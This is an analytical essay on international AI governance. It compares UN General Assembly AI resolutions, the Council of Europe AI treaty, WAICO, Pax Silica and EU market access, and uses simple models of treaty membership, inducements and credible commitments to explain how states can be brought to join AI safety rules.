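The United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, worked from December to win China's support, and that more than 100 governments, including China, had signed up as co-sponsors by the week of adoption. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 21 March 2024, with 123 co-sponsors.

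American diplomats told Axios that they had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. That figure indicates how widely they consulted, but not how many of those countries got their wording into the final text, and the diplomats had an interest in appearing accommodating. Axios did report two changes that developing countries obtained. The resolution recognises that AI threatens jobs, and it treats electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access to the technology.

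These additions benefited both sides. A government whose citizens lack reliable power has little use for a text about trustworthy AI systems, and the new language gave it a reason to back one. The United States gave up very little, since recognising that people need electricity does not oblige anyone to pay for it. The additions also did not weaken what the United States cared about most, because they introduced new subjects without removing any. Unlike a two-page summit declaration, a UN resolution can get longer to make room for them.

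In return, the United States got its preferred description of the goal, AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", into a text that no member state blocked. It also got a statement that the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights apply to AI development. The resolution's firmest line calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, but each government decides which systems those are.

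### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

China put forward its own text three months later on capacity-building, meaning the training, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern a technology. The text had more than 140 sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus, with American support, on 1 July (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

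The draft that the UN (2024) published on 25 June names 28 sponsors, including Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zambia, but no member of the EU or the G7. More than 110 other states must have joined within six days. Co-sponsorship commonly works this way once a text is settled and sure to pass, because joining then carries little risk and staying off the list is somewhat awkward. Their joining mostly shows that the lead sponsor had already removed whatever would have kept them away.

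Several phrases in the draft look like concessions made to win American support. States are to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the decision with whoever owns the technology. They should enjoy equal opportunities in AI "while respecting intellectual property rights". The preamble reaffirms the American resolution by name, and the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI appears four times. The United States could support all this without changing any of its policies. China had co-sponsored the American text in March, and American support in July looks reciprocal, though neither government announced a bargain.

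China gained a record of leadership among developing countries and wording it could use to criticise US policy. One paragraph of the text calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of adoption, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing did not foster such an environment. The paragraph had no visible effect on the restrictions, which the US Treasury finalised that October.

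Fu said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the draft gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" only in international development cooperation, and "an important role" in building AI capacity. It is unclear whether China asked for stronger wording and lost it in the consultations, or never asked. The question of whether the UN should be at the centre of AI governance stayed open, and it came up again two years later.

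### What the wording obliges anyone to do

Every numbered paragraph in an Assembly resolution opens with a verb that shows how much the Assembly is asking. Of the fifteen in the Chinese text, six begin with "calls upon", five with "encourages", and one each with "resolves", "supports", "looks forward to" and "requests".

Only the last of these gives a named person a task with a deadline. The Assembly requests the UN Secretary-General to report at its 80th session on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity, "within existing resources", meaning without extra money. It only encourages governments to put AI into their development plans "where appropriate and in line with their national circumstances and priorities", so nobody could show that a government had failed to comply.

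Both resolutions contain little on safety. According to Lederer, the American one calls on states to monitor AI for potential risks. The Chinese one acknowledges that AI built or used without adequate safeguards "could pose potential risks and challenges". Eight months earlier at Bletchley Park, 28 governments had acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. A sponsor who needs 193 governments not to object has to describe the danger in terms that the least worried among them will accept.

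Both sponsors also left out military uses, and the Chinese draft states that it "does not touch" them. This spared negotiators an argument with defence ministries, and the Assembly can address the subject separately in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and has taken up texts on military AI and autonomous weapons. The exclusion also means that the two most widely backed AI texts in the world do not cover some of the uses people fear most, including AI in nuclear command.

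### A text without a national sponsor

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Compact did not settle who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or how the Dialogue would work. Governments negotiated these points from January to August 2025.

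The negotiations followed a different method from those on the two resolutions of 2024. Diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica served as co-facilitators, running the talks and drafting the text on behalf of all states. The UN (2025) library lists the President of the General Assembly, not any government, as the draft's submitter. So no state had to put its name to a rival's text, and no government could claim the result as its own.

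The successive drafts show what governments argued about. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that under the May 2025 draft, a twenty-person committee would appoint the panel's 40 members. Member states would elect half the committee, and the Secretary-General would choose the other half. In the end, the Secretary-General recommended the 40 and the Assembly appointed them. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the June draft made explicit that the resolution covers only non-military AI. That draft also asked the Assembly's president to start consultations on a further resolution on AI governance, which was the part that pointed most directly towards new rules. By July the negotiators had replaced that request, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA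 resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 26 August 2025 (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). The panel is to publish a yearly assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments don't have to sign or refuse a declaration.

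Neither body has a secure future. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* notes that travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions. It also notes that the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

### The vote on the panel's members

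The first open break came in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees, whose appointment might have been a formality. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and some 70 members did not vote.

According to the UN (2026) record of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States also thought the panel's selection had not been transparent, and that it would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence,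 preferring to work with "like-minded nations".

The panel does not have the kind of authority the United States objected to. It reviews research, and two of its members are American. A government might still dislike it, believing that a scientific body with a UN mandate will eventually provide grounds for regulation. But the same administration was in office when the panel's founding resolution passed by consensus in August 2025, and it did not ask for a vote. Its apparent acceptance of the panel lasted less than six months.

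The United States' objection left it isolated and did not stop the panel. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, along with Russia and China. Uruguay, speaking for the large bloc of developing countries known as the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian expert on the list, not because of any concern about AI governance.

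### The Russian draft of November 2026

Relations between the United States and China had worsened by September 2026. At a Security Council meeting that month, the United States firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Fu Cong, who had thanked the United States for its positive role in July 2024, now accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony.

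Two months later Russia brought a 13-paragraph draft to the Second Committee. According to its title, the draft supported the functioning of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It had only four co-sponsors, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, the same figure it gives for a trade vote at that meeting, while Russian outlets report 42. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but the Russian mission gives the 24th, and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported the result while it was still the evening of the 24th in New York.

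Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western resistance to the draft was clearest on sharing technology and on development aid, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sputnik reports that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that it also affirms a central role for the UN in the global discussion of AI. Fu had wanted something close to this in 2024, but the Chinese text did not contain it.

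According to EconoTimes, the opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive discussions had begun. The EU probably meant the 2027 review of the Compact. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia denied that the text duplicated anything.

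Chumakov dismissed such arguments as pretexts for delay. Procedure was certainly not the Americans' only concern, since they had already voted against the panel. But the other objectors' record supports their argument. Canada, Australia, Norway and the EU had all welcomed the panel in February, and in November they opposed a text presented as supporting it. They still supported the panel, but refused to let one government rewrite, by majority vote, an arrangement that everyone had negotiated together the year before.

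Some of the 57 may also have been voting against the sponsor. Assembly members do this openly, as when thirty states voted in December 2024 against a resolution promoting entrepreneurship, an uncontroversial subject, after a debate about the conduct of its sponsor, Israel. No Western government is on record as opposing the AI draft because it was Russian. But Russia was at war with a neighbour and had North Korea among its four partners, so it was badly placed to win over European governments. It also does not seem to have gathered a wide list of co-sponsors, as the United States and China had for their texts.

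American opposition also does not explain the result by itself. The United States opposed many drafts that week. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) describes votes on nine of twelve drafts in one sitting, and the committee voted on twelve of thirteen in the sitting that took up the AI draft. But the United States lost 134 to 3 on a trade text and 179 to 3 on one about sand and dust storms. Its opposition alone moves very few votes. The AI draft drew 57 because it also lost governments that normally support UN work on AI.

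Support on the other side was weak too, with only 79 states, about two-fifths of the membership, voting in favour. They included Brazil, India, China and Mexico, though Mexico added that everyone should respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia, one of the first 28 sponsors of China's 2024 text, abstained this time because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Its complaint, unlike the Western one, was that the text offered too little of practical use, and a sponsor could have met it with funds.

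| Decision | Who put it forward | Declared backers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | 123 co-sponsors | Consensus |
| AI capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Over 140 sponsors | Consensus |
| Terms of the panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | President of the Assembly | None needed | Consensus |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | Secretary-General | None needed | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
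| Support for the panel and Dialogue, November 2026 | Russia | 4 co-sponsors | 79 to 57 in committee, with 42 or 47 abstentions |

The plenary is due to take up the Russian draft in December 2026. If a majority adopts it, the resolution would have the same formal standing as the two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, but it would be much weaker evidence of what states agree on.

### The price of a binding text

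The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated a treaty instead. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which are not members, helped to negotiate it. China did not take part.

The negotiators loosened the obligations wherever they would have burdened important participants. They argued hardest over private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies in the same way as governments, while the United States and some other non-European participants wanted it to cover only public bodies. Under the compromise, the duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's duties or address the risks by other measures it chooses.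 Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all.

Another exemption matters more for AI safety. The treaty generally does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model largely outside the treaty's scope.

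The remaining commitments still go further than those in any UN resolution on AI. Parties must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, and report to one another on their actions. A party that ignored these duties would be breaking international law.

The treaty has been slow to take effect. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, the EU, Norway and Israel were among those that signed on the first day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. But the treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe, and a year after it opened it had not reached that number.

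Binding texts have less of an advantage in this comparison than one might expect. The treaty's negotiators had to satisfy far fewer governments than the Assembly does, most of them democracies with similar legal traditions, yet they still had to let each state choose how to deal with its own AI companies. Governments read a promise more carefully when it will bind them, and they bargain harder over who is exempt.

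### Is a weak text worth having?

Critics of dilution can point out that these texts have held governments to very little. In 2024 the United States sponsored a resolution that looked forward to further discussion of how to govern AI, and within two years it was telling the UN that AI governance was not the UN's business. This broke no promise, because the resolution contained none. Weak texts may also do some harm. They let a government say that it has dealt with the matter, and a delegation that dislikes a stronger proposal can insist on the wording everyone accepted last time.

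That last worry is easy to overstate, because agreed language, as diplomats call it, protects a position only while a majority wants to respect it. The American amendment of 2024 took its wording from the Global Digital Compact, which governments had adopted only weeks earlier, and it still failed by fifty votes.

Defenders of weak texts usually cite the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to cooperate on research but set no limits on any chemical. Two years later, many of the same governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals that destroy ozone. The convention had given them a forum and a habit of sharing evidence, but by then they also had alarming measurements from Antarctica, and manufacturers could see a way to make substitutes. With advanced AI, experts still dispute the size of the danger, and companies have no safer substitute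 to sell.

In AI diplomacy, too, governments have built on a weak text, though on a small scale. A few lines in the Compact of 2024 led to a detailed mandate in 2025 and a working panel in 2026, even though the most powerful member state turned against it. The paragraphs on sharing technology, which many more governments had sponsored, led to nothing comparable. A paragraph that encourages states to cooperate where appropriate gives negotiators nothing further to decide, but the Compact had named two specific bodies, and negotiators then had to decide how to set them up.

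A sponsor who has to compromise would therefore do better to cut adjectives, or even whole subjects, than the sentence that assigns someone a task. Assigning a task doesn't guarantee that it gets done. The ministers in Seoul also set themselves a deadline for work on thresholds of severe risk, and missed it. They had left the work to themselves and the next host, while the UN text assigned its task to the Secretary-General, whose office exists to carry out such instructions.

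In this way, governments have so far set up a body that assesses research and a meeting where they talk. No General Assembly text contains a request for any state to make its developers hold back a dangerous model. The next chance to make that request will be the 2027 review, when delegations will have just voted 79 to 57 on a text about supporting what already exists.

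## Offering benefits for joining and costs for staying out

An inducement is a benefit that a sponsor offers a state for joining or a cost it places on staying out. For example, an offer of funds might have won Zambia's vote for Russia's draft. An inducement can win over a government with little interest in the rule itself, but that government's signature is then weaker evidence of what it will do later.

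### When a country joins

A government that weighs only its own country's interests will join a rule if

$$b + t + p \ge c$$

where $c$ is the cost of complying, $b$ is the country's own benefit from the rule, $t$ is what the sponsor offers and $p$ is what the country would lose by staying outside. The term $b$ is narrower than it looks. If other countries' restraint makes the world safer, a country enjoys that safety whether or not it joins, so $b$ includes only the extra safety that its own joining brings.

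The table applies this to a rule that developers must test powerful models before release and hold back any that fail. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Country | Cost of complying | Own benefit from joining | Shortfall | Value of training and equipment | Loss of chip supply if outside | Value of a rival's matching promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 45 |
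| Middle power | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Poor importer of AI | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each of the three countries needs a different inducement to join. The importer needs a regulator and trained staff, so help worth 2 would more than cover its shortfall of 1.5. The middle power's data centres depend on foreign chips, and the threat of losing those chips is enough. The leading developer doesn't need training, and suppliers can't afford to lose it as a customer, but it would accept the rule if its main rival did the same. The rival's promise gives the other two no extra reason to join, because they would benefit from it anyway.

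A sponsor that offers only training could therefore collect dozens of importers and still leave the most dangerous models outside the rule.

Sponsors can also lower $c$, for example by letting members leave. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments will want a way out of any limit on AI training because their view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. He recommends four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But easy withdrawal also makes each member's promise worth less to the others.

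### Why good agreements tend to stay small

A country free rides when it benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Free riding is a risk in AI safety because a model that refuses to help build a biological weapon also protects people in countries that had no part in making it safe. No world government can compel states to sign an agreement, so they must have their own reasons to join and stay. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) treats an agreement as stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

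A simple version of his argument, which he developed in later work, needs only the $b$ and $c$ already defined. Suppose there are $N$ identical countries, and that each one's restraint costs it $c$ and gives every country, itself included, a benefit $b$. If $b$ is smaller than $c$, no country acts alone. If $Nb$ is larger than $c$, all of them would be better off if everyone acted. A group of $k$ countries finds joint restraint worthwhile once $kb \ge c$, so the smallest group that can work has

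$$k^* = \lceil c/b \rceil$$

members, which means $c/b$ rounded up. This group is stable, because if one member left, the rest would no longer find restraint worthwhile and the leaver would lose the benefit too. A larger group is not. A member that leaves saves $c$ and loses only $b$, since the others carry on without it.

In this model, many countries sign only when full cooperation would gain them little. With 100 countries and $b = 1$, a cost of 3.5 gives a stable agreement of four members. Each member gains 0.5, while full cooperation would give every country 96.5. If the cost is 95.5, the stable agreement has 96 members, but full cooperation would give each country only 4.5.

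Negotiators can also get more members by asking less of each. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) compares agreements that demand a lot from a few countries with agreements that demand little from many. Countries gain little by breaking a weak rule, so a mild threat of retaliation is enough to deter them. Members are also more likely to carry out a mild threat, because they retaliate by dropping their own restraint, which hurts them too. The New Delhi declaration, with 89 countries and almost no demands, is the second type of agreement, though India had other reasons for keeping its text undemanding.

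The assumption that countries are identical fits AI poorly, because so few states host frontier developers. A small, demanding agreement could cover most of the danger if it included the right states, though how long it would do so is disputed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of AI far smarter than humans. A testing rule would be less vulnerable than a halt to outsiders catching up, because it would slow its members much less.

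### How the Montreal Protocol combined both tools

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a treaty escaping Barrett's trap. It covered ozone-destroying chemicals, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect only after at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified it, so no government had to make cuts under the treaty while most of its competitors did nothing.

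Poorer members had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay poorer members' additional costs of switching to substitutes, such as the cost of new equipment for a refrigerator factory. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries as large as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

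Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, later stopped selling to them, and also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the same standards. Barrett (2003) argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that the threat of these restrictions was believable because it was in members' interest to carry it out. Their manufacturers did not want to compete with firms that still used the old chemicals, and as membership grew, non-members had fewer places left to sell.

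Every UN member state now belongs to the Protocol, but the inducements were only part of the reason. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, studied the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s and concluded that the treaty largely recorded what they were already willing to do. The US government had estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth dozens of times what it cost the country, even if no other country followed. With $b$ that large, the United States, the richest producer, needed no inducement. The fund and the trade limits mattered most for countries that expected less from the treaty or could not afford the switch.

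### How far AI safety resembles ozone

Advanced AI also depends on chips that few companies can make, and Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty around this. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused could face economic sanctions and lose access to chips. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state this way, but they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

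The comparison with ozone is weaker for software. A customs officer can stop a shipment of refrigerators, but anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes it. Developers can also let foreign customers use chips remotely. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such access through overseas data centres, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

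Penalties also work badly against the states whose support matters most. Ozone treaty members could shut out a small producer without much harm to themselves, but few countries can do without American models and chips or Chinese minerals. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals. A government that tried to punish the United States or China over a testing rule would probably suffer more than its target.

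The largest existing penalty in AI is the United States' restriction on exports of advanced chips to China, in place since 2022 on national security grounds. China would not regain access by testing its models more carefully, and it faces the restrictions whether or not it joins a safety rule, so they add nothing to $p$. The United States could turn them into an inducement by offering to relax them in return for verified safety measures, but it would then give up part of the lead that it adopted them to protect.

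### What aid has bought at the United Nations

Research on foreign aid gives some idea of what payment can achieve. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the aid a country received while on the Council with what it received before and after. American aid rose by 59% during the term, and aid from UN agencies by 8%. For a typical developing country, this meant about $16 million more a year from the United States. The increase was about $45 million in years when the Council dealt with major crises, as identified from newspaper coverage.

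The timing makes other explanations unlikely. Aid rose around the time a country was elected to the Council and fell back when it left, although its poverty had not changed. These results suggest that the United States thought Council votes were worth paying for. Kuziemko and Werker did not measure votes, however, so their results do not show how many the aid changed.

Council members have also received IMF loans on easier terms. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2015) examined up to 314 loan programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. They found that countries on the Council had about 30% fewer conditions attached to their loans. They attribute this to the IMF's largest shareholders wanting influence on the Council.

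In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and concluded that American aid did buy votes. They found the clearest effect for grants and general budget support, which governments can spend with few restrictions, and no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors. It is hard to tell from such data whether aid won the votes, because a donor may give more to governments that already agree with it.

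Research on China has the same difficulty. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher and colleagues, 2018) found that African governments that more often voted with China received more Chinese aid. That could mean that China rewards votes with aid, that aid leads governments to vote with China, or that governments close to China both vote with it more often and receive more aid.

Threats have a mixed record. Yemen voted in 1990 against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the United States cut off about $70 million in aid. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that supported a General Assembly resolution on the status of Jerusalem. It passed by 128 votes to 9, and large aid recipients such as Egypt and Jordan voted for it. Those governments cared a great deal about the subject, and so many others voted the same way that it was difficult to punish them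 all.

### Does support last when payment stops?

None of these studies tracked how recipient governments behaved for long after the money ended. Kuziemko and Werker found that aid quickly returned to normal once a country left its seat on the UN Security Council. A recipient that knows this has little reason to keep supporting the donor afterwards.

A rival can also make a better offer. Honduras recognised Taiwan for decades and received aid from it, but switched to China in 2023. Taiwan's government said Honduras had asked it for nearly $2.5 billion before the switch. One case can't show how common this is, but a sponsor that buys support for an AI rule could face the same risk wherever another power is willing to pay.

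Payments win more durable support when they give people in the recipient country a lasting interest in the rule, which paying for a vote does not do. Once the Multilateral Fund had paid for a factory's new equipment, its owner had little reason to return to CFCs, and firms that sold the substitutes had a reason to defend the rule. A sponsor of an AI safety commitment could get a similar effect by paying for a testing laboratory and the training of its staff. A later government could still close the laboratory, but people with jobs and expertise there would object.

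### China's offer of training and a seat

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. He demanded that developing countries have an equal right to AI, and he also supported risk-based testing and keeping AI under human control. China followed the initiative with a capacity-building plan in 2024, shortly after the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the same subject. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

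WAICO has a signed founding agreement and has begun to meet. Twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, with most of the others from Africa and Asia. Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Xinhua reported that WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November.

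Fewer have gone on to ratify or accept the agreement. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, making China the first to ratify, and Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it. Whether the agreement is legally in force is unclear. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date it took effect, but gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

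WAICO members mostly get help with using AI. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, as well as cooperation with ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Members also want this kind of help. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

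Safety is among WAICO's stated aims. Members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and Xi asked for greater awareness of risk in his Shanghai speech. Iran's delegation proposed a department for AI ethics. But the official accounts of the agreement do not mention any duty to test a model or hold one back, and most members have no frontier developers that such a duty could apply to. China does have them, so its conduct would be the best test of whether WAICO supports safety.

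The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country had joined Waico by October. This is unsurprising given the joining condition, since training places are worth little to rich countries and signing might annoy the United States. Poorer countries give up very little by joining, and the prospect of Chinese help could be enough to persuade them even if they had no view on AI safety.

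### Pax Silica's offer of secure supplies

The United States built its group, Pax Silica, around the goods that AI needs. It began in December 2025, when officials from the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed a declaration on reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to apply political pressure. Evertiq reports in *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026. The declaration has 26 signatories and is not binding, according to The Standard.

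On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes a shared task of protecting sensitive technology, including software and chipmaking equipment, and critical infrastructure such as ports, data networks and power supplies. The signatories also agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on subjects such as policies that favour innovation and the adoption of AI in key industries.

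The declaration contains no promise about testing models or limiting their release, so a government can meet every expectation in it while its developers release any model they like. The signatories do want to prevent the theft and misuse of sensitive technology, which would help safety somewhat because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. A working group on "security and resilience" might eventually address model safety too.

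Members can hope for investment and a place in supply chains that the United States trusts, but the direct payments are small or uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how the money will be found and monitored.

The day after the announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. Xi's 2023 initiative had included much the same complaint. Pax Silica is devoted to reducing dependence on rival suppliers, and China is the obvious rival, although the State Department said in December 2025 that the group was not meant to isolate any one country. The objection fits other members' behavior less well. Kazakhstan belongs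 to both groups, and within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance.

Australia's choice shows why membership of either group is a poor measure of support for safety rules. A country can join Pax Silica to get chips or WAICO to get training and have no opinion on testing. It can also want safety talks with the other side, which joining one group doesn't prevent.

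### The EU market

The EU ties market access directly to safety rules. Under its AI Act, a foreign company that wants to offer a general-purpose model in the EU must follow the same rules as a European one. Companies offering the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, although the EU has postponed others that cover high-risk uses. A company that refuses to comply can face fines or lose access to a market of about 450 million people.

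European rules can spread without any foreign government agreeing to them. Bradford (2020), in *The Brussels Effect*, explains that companies often apply the EU's strict standard everywhere when making separate versions would cost more. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected this to happen for some AI rules, particularly among large American companies. Testing requirements are a good candidate, since a developer that has tested a model for Europe already has the results when it releases the model elsewhere. A decision to withhold a model need not carry over to other countries, because a company can withhold it only in Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with a model that could process images, citing uncertainty about European regulation. The EU's AI Act also leaves a gap for systems that a company develops but never places on the market.

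Governments, too, change their rules when the EU offers market access in return. Japan added protections for Europeans' personal data before the EU agreed in 2019 to let such data flow there freely. The AI Act allows a narrower exchange, an agreement under which the EU accepts safety assessments by approved bodies in another country. Such an agreement would save exporters money and give their government a reason to maintain competent assessors. It would matter most to middle powers with companies that sell to Europe.

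| Offer | What a joiner gains | What it accepts in return | Safety conduct required |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Training, shared technology and a founding member's seat | Cooperation on AI development and governance | No duty to test or restrict models in official accounts |
| San Francisco Declaration | Closer ties to trusted suppliers | Protection of technology and infrastructure | Efforts against theft and misuse, with no rule on releasing models |
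| EU market access | Sales in the EU | Company compliance with the AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models |

China and the United States could make their offers conditional in the same way. China could reserve some training places for people who will evaluate models, and fund the institutions that employ them. The United States could make reliable chip supplies depend on whether a data centre is secure and its customers test their models. Either condition would make joining less attractive, so a sponsor that mainly wants more members than its rival has a reason not to impose one.

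Neither power has much to offer the other through these groups. Each could offer its own restraint, as with the leading developer in the example, but they discuss that outside the groups. Before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that an emergency mechanism the two sides had discussed in September was still not operating.

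## Making a promise believable

In the testing rule example, the leading developer joined because its main rival's matching promise was worth 45 to it. The promise was worth that much only if the leading developer fully believed it. If the leading developer thought its rival had only a 50% chance of keeping its word, the promise would be worth about 22, and the leading developer would stay out. Joining would make sense only if it thought the chance was at least about 78%. A government that wants something in return for a promise therefore has to make a credible commitment, one that others have reason to believe it will keep.

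### Why a cheap promise carries little information

Suppose a government promises to hold back any AI model that fails a safety test. If other governments believe the promise, the government that made it gains 10 points, perhaps because a rival slows down or a trading partner drops a restriction. It gets that benefit whether or not it means to keep its word, and outsiders can't tell whether it is sincere. Signing a declaration takes officials' time and raises awkward questions at home, which subtracts 1 point for any government. Sincere and insincere governments both come out 9 points ahead, so both sign. If outsiders thought beforehand that half of all governments were sincere, they have no reason to raise that estimate for the ones that signed.

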